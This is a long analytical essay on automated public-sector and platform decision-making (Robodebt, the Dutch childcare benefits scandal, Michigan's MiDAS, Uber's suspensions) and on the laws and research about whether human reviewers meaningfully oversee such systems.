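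The caseworker's mistake is also easier to notice, since whoever covers her desk while she is on holiday will probably spot it. The software's mistakes are all alike, so none of them stands out. Staff mostly see the claims that the software refers to them, while the 320 extra wrong decisions a day go straight to claimants, few of whom know how the agency should have read a payslip.

One advantage of uniform errors is that once staff understand the fault, they can search the database for everyone it affected. They can't search this way for claims that a tired caseworker misread.

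Managers have the most control over the last of the three factors. Stopping the faulty update after two days would have limited the damage to 640 decisions. But the formula works only if people agree on what counts as wrong. An operator who checks software only against its specification will see no rise in errors when it perfectly carries out an unlawful instruction. The formula also counts finding a fault and stopping it as one event, but in Australia they were five years apart.

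### Robodebt

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme was later investigated by a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, took the annual earnings that employers had reported to the tax office and averaged them over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then compared the average with what the person had declared. If the average was higher and the person did not explain why, the system raised a debt. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. For example, someone might earn $26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and truthfully declare no income for the second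 half. Averaging over the year gives her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits.

She then had to prove her innocence, in some cases with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

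Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and asking employers for details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, and reviewing them all at the old pace would have taken the officers 43 years.

Plenty of people saw the problem.

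| When | Who raised it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which made benefits policy | The cabinet proposal left out averaging and said that no new law was needed |
| December 2016 | Journalists and the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare body | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who asked whether averaging was legal | Officials gave a false explanation, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's favourable report |
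| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members, who set aside individual debts | Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November |

LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, dates the first legal advice to November 2014, before the scheme had raised any debts. The fault had therefore been found before it did any damage, and all the damage happened while people who knew of the problem, or could have known, let it continue. The department could contain most warnings because it controlled how each one was handled. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a ruling for one person did little to help others. When a woman took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated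 it as zero, hoping to end the case without a judgment on averaging. In a second case that year, the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. A class action settled for A$112 million in 2020, but lawyers reopened the matter after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). In September, Parliament passed a bill to stop the payments from reducing people's benefits or raising their tax (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The payments are due by the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax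 free*). Caulfield reported in August that the firm that financed the class action had gone to the appeals court over the payout (*Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

Few individuals have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the royal commission had referred to it. It found that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who as minister had taken the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used as evidence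 in a criminal trial. All the investigations the royal commission recommended have now finished, according to Canberra Daily.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials did much of the damage by hand. The tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked their costs later. Officials read the law to mean that a parent who could not account for a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading until October 2019. When fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency, they also treated all its clients as suspects. In 2014 they stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one such agency, before establishing that any of the parents had done anything wrong.

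From 2013 the tax authority used a model to help decide which applications officials checked. The model scored applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to staff. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, note that it used nationality as a predictor, so officials were more likely to check foreigners' applications. An official who found a receipt missing applied the same all-or-nothing rule as before.

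In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in an internal memo that it had treated the families from the childminding agency wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the same stoppages in August 2017 and also called for compensation. Parents had been bringing cases for years, but officials could cite the court's rulings in their defence, and the judges cited the statute. Journalists and members of parliament broke this deadlock through persistence. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed the legislature and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The cabinet resigned a month later.

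The state pays each parent it recognises as a victim at least €30,000, and more to those with larger losses. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 of them. Progress has been slow partly because caseworkers have to reconstruct what happened in each case. The Dutch authorities had no single calculation to reverse, whereas Australia could identify the debts based on averaging and cancel them together. In January 2021, prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. That December, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data.

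### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and allowed it to accuse people of fraud without any human involvement. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court decision, describes how claimants alleged it worked. MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did over fortnights. If the result conflicted with what the person had declared, MiDAS sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, in effect, whether they had lied on purpose. If they didn't answer within ten days, it found by default that they had committed fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

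Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had passed. Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern, and in April 2015 a union and several claimants sued in federal court. The agency stopped the fully automatic decisions that summer, after almost two years.

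It then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from that period. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much the staff helped, but 44% is still a very poor error rate for findings that involved staff. A later section discusses why reviewers let so many errors through.

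Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could also claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process. That October the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The ruling may matter more than the amount of money, because a refund only gives people back their own money, often years after they needed it.

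### How much of this was the software's fault?

Robodebt had ordinary software faults. The platform sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when employers' names did not match. Nobody had tested the screens on the people who would use them. Fixing all of this would not have made the scheme lawful, because averaging was the policy. If the Dutch tax authority had deleted its risk model, officials would have demanded the same ruinous repayments from a different selection of parents until the court or the legislature changed the rule. The problem with MiDAS was between a software fault and a legal rule. Treating silence as proof of fraud was a choice about how to set up the system, and the agency could drop it without a new statute.

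The right remedy depends on these distinctions. Better testing would have caught the double counting in Robodebt but not the averaging, because every test would have shown that the program divided the annual figure correctly.

Policy and software are still hard to separate completely. The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard that compliance officers had long used averaging by hand "as a last resort", after searching for payslips and asking employers without success. Two of the officials who developed Robodebt believed that the new system did the same in principle, and both inquiries accepted that they sincerely believed this. The arithmetic was the same, but the system skipped the officer's search and averaged whenever someone failed to respond, so the last resort was used for three people in four. A rule that does limited harm when an official must work through a file before using it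 can become a different policy when software applies it to everyone who misses a letter.

### Did automation keep ministers from knowing?

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI systems may come to resemble the ministers and eunuchs of imperial China who controlled which documents reached the emperor. The ruler keeps the right to decide but depends on whoever selects and drafts the papers. Niu cites Robodebt as an example, saying automation shielded the cabinet from the effects of its policy and kept the scheme going long after complaints would have overwhelmed a manual bureaucracy.

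The cabinet was badly informed when it approved Robodebt in March 2015. Its spending committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and members relied on finance department summaries, usually paying little attention to the attachments. Robodebt was part of one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio. Officials wrote the papers the committee used, before the automated system existed. The two Australian inquiries disagree about whether these conditions excuse Morrison. The royal commission thought he should have asked why a legal problem he had been told about in February had vanished by March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought any minister working at that pace would have relied on the department's assurance. If the second view is right, the volume of business was enough to reduce ministers to approving what others had prepared, even without software.

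Niu's account is weaker for the period after the launch. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with false debts, including a young man's suicide, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the responsible minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. The department paused the system temporarily, then resumed it. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the next government says that ministers "dismissed or ignored" such concerns for almost five years. That is a political opponent's description, but the royal commission's chronology supports it. Ministers also attacked their critics in the press, so they had evidently heard the criticism.

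Niu is right that officers working by hand could not have sent 20,000 notices a week, but the limit would have been the number of officers, not complaints causing the bureaucracy to collapse. Dutch officials enforced their all-or-nothing rule for years, and complaints did not bring the office down. In Australia, automation did not absorb the complaints either. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

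Niu also tests the wider theory on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. In years after a country's online public services had improved, a public database of AI incidents was less likely to contain any entry from that country. The main estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A second method meets that standard but can use only six of the countries. Niu acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if digitally advanced governments had fewer failures. Another problem is that the database collects incidents that became public, many involving private companies, so it cannot show what a minister knew.

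The evidence better supports the narrower claim that automation removed one ordinary way for an agency to learn that its policy was failing, because it removed the officers who would have called an employer and discovered that a debt was false. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes and give them a way to report problems afterwards. It also recommended that departments publish the rules their systems apply, and that the government consider creating a body to monitor automated decisions. With these measures, senior officials would learn of problems sooner. But the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, cautioned in the report's preface that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day.

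## What the law means by human involvement

Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff had taken part in them, so a person's involvement does not show that anyone controlled the result. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control. They had weapons in mind, but the conditions are general enough to apply to a benefits office.

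One condition, called tracking, is that the system, including the staff and procedures around the software, responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The other, called tracing, is that someone can follow what the system did back to at least one person who understood how it worked and their own responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. The Dutch computer that pays child benefit after a birth responds to the reason parliament created the benefit, although nobody approves a standard payment. An official who approved every letter from software that misreads four-weekly payslips would be in the loop, but the payments would no longer respond to what people earn.

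A system can also meet one condition and fail the other. Robodebt's debts were easy to trace to officials who knew that the system averaged annual income. The system failed on tracking because its calculation left out what a person had earned in each fortnight, which was what mattered in law. An agency that buys a fraud model is more likely to fail on tracing. The vendor understands the model, a manager understands the threshold, and a caseworker understands the claimants, but perhaps none of them understands enough to answer for a refusal.

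Tracking also has a weakness, because someone must decide whose reasons count. If a minister wants claims from an opposition town delayed, software that delays them responds perfectly to the minister's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so they would not call this meaningful control, but an agency still needs a statute or a court to settle which reasons qualify.

### What a reviewer needs

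Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, says control depends on working conditions: what information reaches the responsible person, how much time that person has, whether anyone understands how the system fails, and whether the organisation's rules permit an intervention. Crick is a scientific adviser to the UK government but wrote in a personal capacity.

A caseworker at the invented agency reviews claims before the software's decisions go out. She needs information, including the payslips as well as the score, and some account of the claims the software tends to get wrong. She also needs time, because with four reviewers instead of 167, each claim would get 29 seconds instead of twenty minutes. She needs the competence to notice that an employer pays every four weeks and to know how the rules treat that. Finally, she needs the independence to form her own view of a claim without her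 manager holding disagreements against her, and the authority to stop the letter.

None of these can make up for the lack of another. A reviewer with twenty minutes but no payslips can only reread the score. Independence is probably the hardest to supply because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Crick also cites Johann Laux's argument that the institution's incentives and capacity determine whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial. Even a conscientious caseworker can't provide substantive oversight with a target of 1,000 approvals a day.

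### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

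Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having somebody sign off on them. EU data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidance they drafted in 2017. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, welcomed the draft's warning that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* that staff who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles don't count. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, human involvement counts when someone with the authority and competence to change the decision thoroughly assesses all the relevant data.

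Another way out is to split the work between a company that calculates and one that decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked what information SCHUFA held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It added that its customers made the decisions.

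In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, even though the bank decides whether to lend. Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. On the effects, they relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody could have given OQ the information that Article 22 decisions entitle people to, because SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not have made the decision and the bank did not know how the score worked.

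The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it binds organisations even if no individual invokes it.

If the benefits agency bought its fraud score from a company and refused nearly everyone above the threshold, the judgment would probably apply to the company. It is less clear whether the judgment applies when the agency's own analysts produce the score and its caseworkers follow it. The court's reasoning fits this case, since a caseworker who almost always follows a score adds as little to the decision as the banks did. But the court was worried about a loophole that arises with three parties, and it gave no figure for how closely someone must follow a score before the score plays a determining role.

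### A rule that starts from the system's purpose

The EU's AI Act avoids much of this difficulty because adding a human reviewer doesn't cancel the Act's duties for high-risk uses. These uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, hiring and managing workers, and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. Another article requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

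The Act has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do only preparatory work and don't materially influence the outcome. But the exemption never applies to a system on the list that profiles individuals, so a provider could not rely on it for a score that rates claimants for fraud. The Act's more serious limitation is that it covers only AI. The definition generally excludes software that follows rules written entirely by people, so a program like Robodebt's would probably not have been covered by the Act but would still have been subject to Article 22.

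The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 also guarantees less oversight than its wording suggests, because a provider can supply an override button to an office whose staff have no time to use it.

### Uber's drivers

For a driver who works through an app, losing access to the account can amount to dismissal. California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, concerns employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR already applied to such decisions.

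On August 17, 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. A French human rights group had complained on behalf of 171 drivers, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The case concerned events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as those who appeared to have taken detours to inflate a fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. Low customer ratings led to temporary suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked.

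The Dutch authority found that Uber had violated the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, attributes the first finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has stopped the violations.

Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge suspensions, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that no one permanently lost an account over suspected fraud without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the years in question and leaves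 out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. It is relevant to the size of the fine, which the authority calculated as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, but not to whether the suspensions were lawful.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Three earlier Dutch fines against the company also remain unresolved, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026).

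Even if the fine survives, a finding that no people were involved does not establish how much involvement would be enough. A company's cheapest response would be to hire someone to click "confirm". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered something similar in 2023, when drivers challenged permanent deactivations for alleged fraud. Uber pointed to staff who had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. European judges can therefore examine whether a human review was meaningful, provided a driver brings them a case.

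### When adding a reviewer removes the protection

Most of these safeguards apply because nobody is meaningfully involved, which gives organisations a reason to involve somebody, at least on paper.

| Rule | What triggers it | Effect of adding a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | The rule no longer applies, if the review is genuine |
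| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The purpose of the AI system | None |
| UK GDPR Article 22C | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The safeguards no longer apply, if the involvement is meaningful |
| UK rule for intelligence services | A decision process that gives no human an opportunity to influence it | The rule no longer applies, even if the reviewer never uses the opportunity |
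| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | The agency can argue that the rule does not apply |

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rules came fully into force on February 5, 2026. The old law prohibited solely automated decisions in principle, but according to *UK data reforms unpacked*, by the law firm Freshfields, the ban now covers only significant decisions that use special categories of data, such as health, religious belief or political opinion. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the bill would remove people's right not to have computers make other significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

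Article 22C replaces the general prohibition with four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The safeguards apply to significant decisions that use personal data and are taken with "no meaningful human involvement".

Suppose the benefits agency is British and its software refuses the warehouse worker's claim. If nobody reviewed the refusal, she is entitled to all four safeguards. If a reviewer was meaningfully involved, Article 22C gives her none of them, although she may still have an ordinary right of appeal under benefits law. The agency therefore has an incentive to describe its reviewers as meaningfully involved. A reviewer with twenty minutes and the payslips would presumably qualify, and one with 29 seconds should not. Forty reviewers would have just under five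 minutes per claim. It is unclear from the Act whether that is enough, because the Act doesn't define "meaningful" beyond requiring anyone judging the matter to consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

The agency is also the first to judge whether its own reviewers' involvement is meaningful. If it wrongly decides that it is, it won't send the claimant the information that Article 22C requires. That information would have alerted her to the automated decision, so without it she may never find out that there is a classification to dispute.

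Lawmakers need a dividing line. Without one, a caseworker who totals a claimant's wages in a spreadsheet might have to provide every safeguard meant for a fully automated refusal. But the UK's line removes all four safeguards at once, on the assumption that a person's involvement makes them unnecessary. Michigan's staff-assisted fraud findings suggest that this assumption is unsafe.

Ministers may issue regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. These regulations could require that a reviewer have a minimum amount of time and access to the file, but they could also declare that a brief check is sufficient.

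The rules are looser for policing and looser still for intelligence work. A police force can withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then be meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore doesn't count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened, even if no officer ever does.

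### Homeland Security's classifications

American federal agencies have a similar incentive under M-25-21, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on AI. The "high-impact" label in the federal inventory comes from this memorandum and depends on whether a system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security listed several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, then classified them as not high-impact because the department did not fully rely on their output. Emily Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole. She argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) that people cannot review a machine's output without being influenced by it.

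One of the tools is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software picks out objects in the camera image, judges whether each is likely to be a person, and alerts agents. The department says the software "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

The tower is a harder case than Froude allows. An agent who answers an alert can see whether it was a person or a cow, and must still decide what to do. A rancher's phone call would send officers to the same place, and few people would say that the rancher had made the arrest. Froude's claim that an encounter with armed agents can itself have a significant effect on a migrant is stronger, because the alert has already helped bring about that encounter.

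The department's reasoning looks weaker for Froude's other example, an app called ELITE, which immigration officers use to map potential deportation targets in an area. Officers who use the map start with people the software has selected, and they can't tell from the map why the software included one household and not another.

The wording also counts against the department. An output need only be "a" principal basis for a decision, so the software's output can qualify even if a human's final judgment is another. Still, if any influence were enough, the memorandum would cover every tool whose output an official reads, including translation software. A better test would be what the official could check without the tool, and the agent standing at the fence could check more than the officer with the map.

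The memorandum's safeguards include an impact assessment, a way for affected people to appeal and adequate staff training. By citing its human reviewers, the department avoids a duty to train them properly. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a high-impact tool, so the department could have sought a waiver instead, but it would have had to admit that the tool was high-impact.

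### A duty to inquire

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) looks for protection outside data law. English courts already require public authorities to find out what they need to know before they use their powers. Huq argues that this duty applies to decisions in which an official approves a machine's recommendation, where Article 22C may offer no protection.

The duty takes its name from a 1970s case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The local council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools and had to choose pupils for them before term began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old one.

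Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and an unsatisfactory selection process was not enough by itself. The minister knew of the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them, so in Diplock's view he had not informed himself adequately.

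Income averaging under Robodebt would do badly on both counts, because it addressed the wrong legal question and officials failed to get the payslips needed to answer the right one.

In Huq's view, an authority that relies substantially on an AI recommendation must inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. At the benefits agency, an official who signs refusals for every claim with a fraud score of 15 or more would have to know how often such claims are fraudulent, and whether anyone had tested the score on people with irregular pay. The agency has to know more about the score when the official follows it more closely. A nominal reviewer would therefore increase the agency's legal burden, which is the opposite of the effect under Article 22C.

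The main weakness is that courts defer so much to authorities. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a later case, the court said that an authority does not breach the duty merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, since facts about a system become central to a rational decision once officials rely on it heavily. Craig's worry seems stronger where a vendor has supplied a polished test report, because an authority that read it could say it had inquired, and a deferential court might agree.

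The duty binds public authorities, so it would not have helped Uber's drivers. A claimant also has to discover that software was involved and then go to court. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, gave a lecture on how judicial review is, and is not yet, suited to scrutinising automated decisions. Huq's proposal is a modest step, in which judges would extend a doctrine about what ministers know to cover what agencies know about their software.

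### What the parliamentary committee proposed

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on September 14, would change the trigger. The committee of MPs and peers concluded that the presence of a human in the loop is not enough. According to Crick, it wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

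The committee calls for an AI Bill and an independent regulator that could take systems off the market, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. Under its recommendations, systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Every company in the supply chain would have duties matched to its role, which would make it harder for a business in SCHUFA's position to say that its customers make the decisions. Anyone deploying AI with significant effects on people would have to disclose that they are using it and explain what it is for.

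That last duty would depend on the effect on the person, so the benefits agency couldn't avoid it by adding reviewers. Even if an official had read her whole file, the warehouse worker would learn that software had played a part, and she could then ask what the official had done.

Agencies could still argue over the terms of a new law. The committee wants the Bill to sort systems by risk and leave much of the detail to codes of practice, and "high risk" might prove as open to interpretation as "high-impact" did at Homeland Security. The duty to disclose is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends on significant effects rather than a system's risk ranking.

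The government had two months to respond. It made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

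## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Requiring reviewers to be informed, independent and free to act does not ensure that they will notice errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human review. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Their drafters rarely cited evidence that review works. Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them.

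That was a fair reading in 2022, but reviewers did better in later trials with child-protection teams and with real court files.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Checking a machine's answer takes much more effort than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how this affects reviewers by asking 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the answers themselves and knew which were wrong. Some workers, chosen at random, had to type in the right figure whenever they marked an answer as wrong. They marked fewer answers as wrong and missed more real errors than workers who only had to tick a box. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was about the same. A benefits agency that requires written reasons for overruling its software, but not for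 agreeing with it, should also expect fewer corrections.

A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers were already trying hard and found the task difficult. The workers caught 82% of typing errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules. The invented agency's misread payslips belong to this harder type, because the software copies the figures correctly and then misapplies a rule to them.

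Reviewers who see the software's answer first tend to use it as the starting point for their own judgment, which psychologists call anchoring. A missing payslip looks more suspicious in a file marked "fraud score 17" than in the same file without a score. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who worked with AI anchored more strongly when they had less time.

Reviewers' skills also fade. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where operators supervised machines that had taken over much of their work. Designers had automated what they could and left people the rest, so operators faced the hardest problems with skills they seldom practised. A caseworker who assessed claims by hand for ten years may recognise an odd payslip at once, but one who has only reviewed the software's results may never learn to.

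Most reviewers also see few errors. If the software gets 2% of claims wrong, someone who checks 30 random claims a day will see about three errors a week. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven answers that counted towards the results were wrong, so people had constant reason to stay alert. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people who used tools that gave direct answers relied on them more over time, and then missed even obvious errors.

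Even experts are tempted to save effort. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who supervise AI agents. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Reviewers who are short of time can miss errors even when they have no machine to defer to. Each year, debt collectors ask the Superior Court of Los Angeles County for up to 30,000 default judgments, which are rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's lawyers have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers rechecked 188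 granted judgments and found that 4% should not have been granted at all because of defects, and another 10% should have been for less money.

Several of these causes may explain why 44% of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even though staff had taken part in them. Staff probably saw each case already presented as fraud by the software, and if the claimant had never seen the questionnaire, the file held no response from them to contradict that. This is a guess, because nobody ran an experiment on those staff.

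### Who takes the blame

The reviewer usually gets the blame for a missed error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human can absorb the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, even though that person had little control over what happened. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

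Green finds that vendors and courts decide in advance that human reviewers are responsible for catching mistakes. Northpointe developed COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The company acknowledged that the score can be wrong and said staff should override it "as appropriate". Wisconsin's supreme court accepted the use of COMPAS in sentencing on the understanding that judges would exercise discretion over each score. If a score turns out to be wrong, it will seem that the judge should have noticed, although the company knows much more about how its score fails.

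The same could happen to a caseworker at the invented agency who has 29 seconds per file. The record of a wrongful refusal would show that she approved it. Unless the agency also records how long she had and what she could see, an investigator may conclude that she was careless.

### Do officials defer to machines?

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer makes an omission error by doing nothing because the software raised no alert, and a commission error by following wrong advice despite evidence against it. Police officers in London who supervised live facial recognition made many commission errors. According to Green, they judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

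Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for the same tendency in Dutch public administration and did not find it. Participants in their experiments played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10, supposedly 95% accurate at predicting performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and told others that consultants had.

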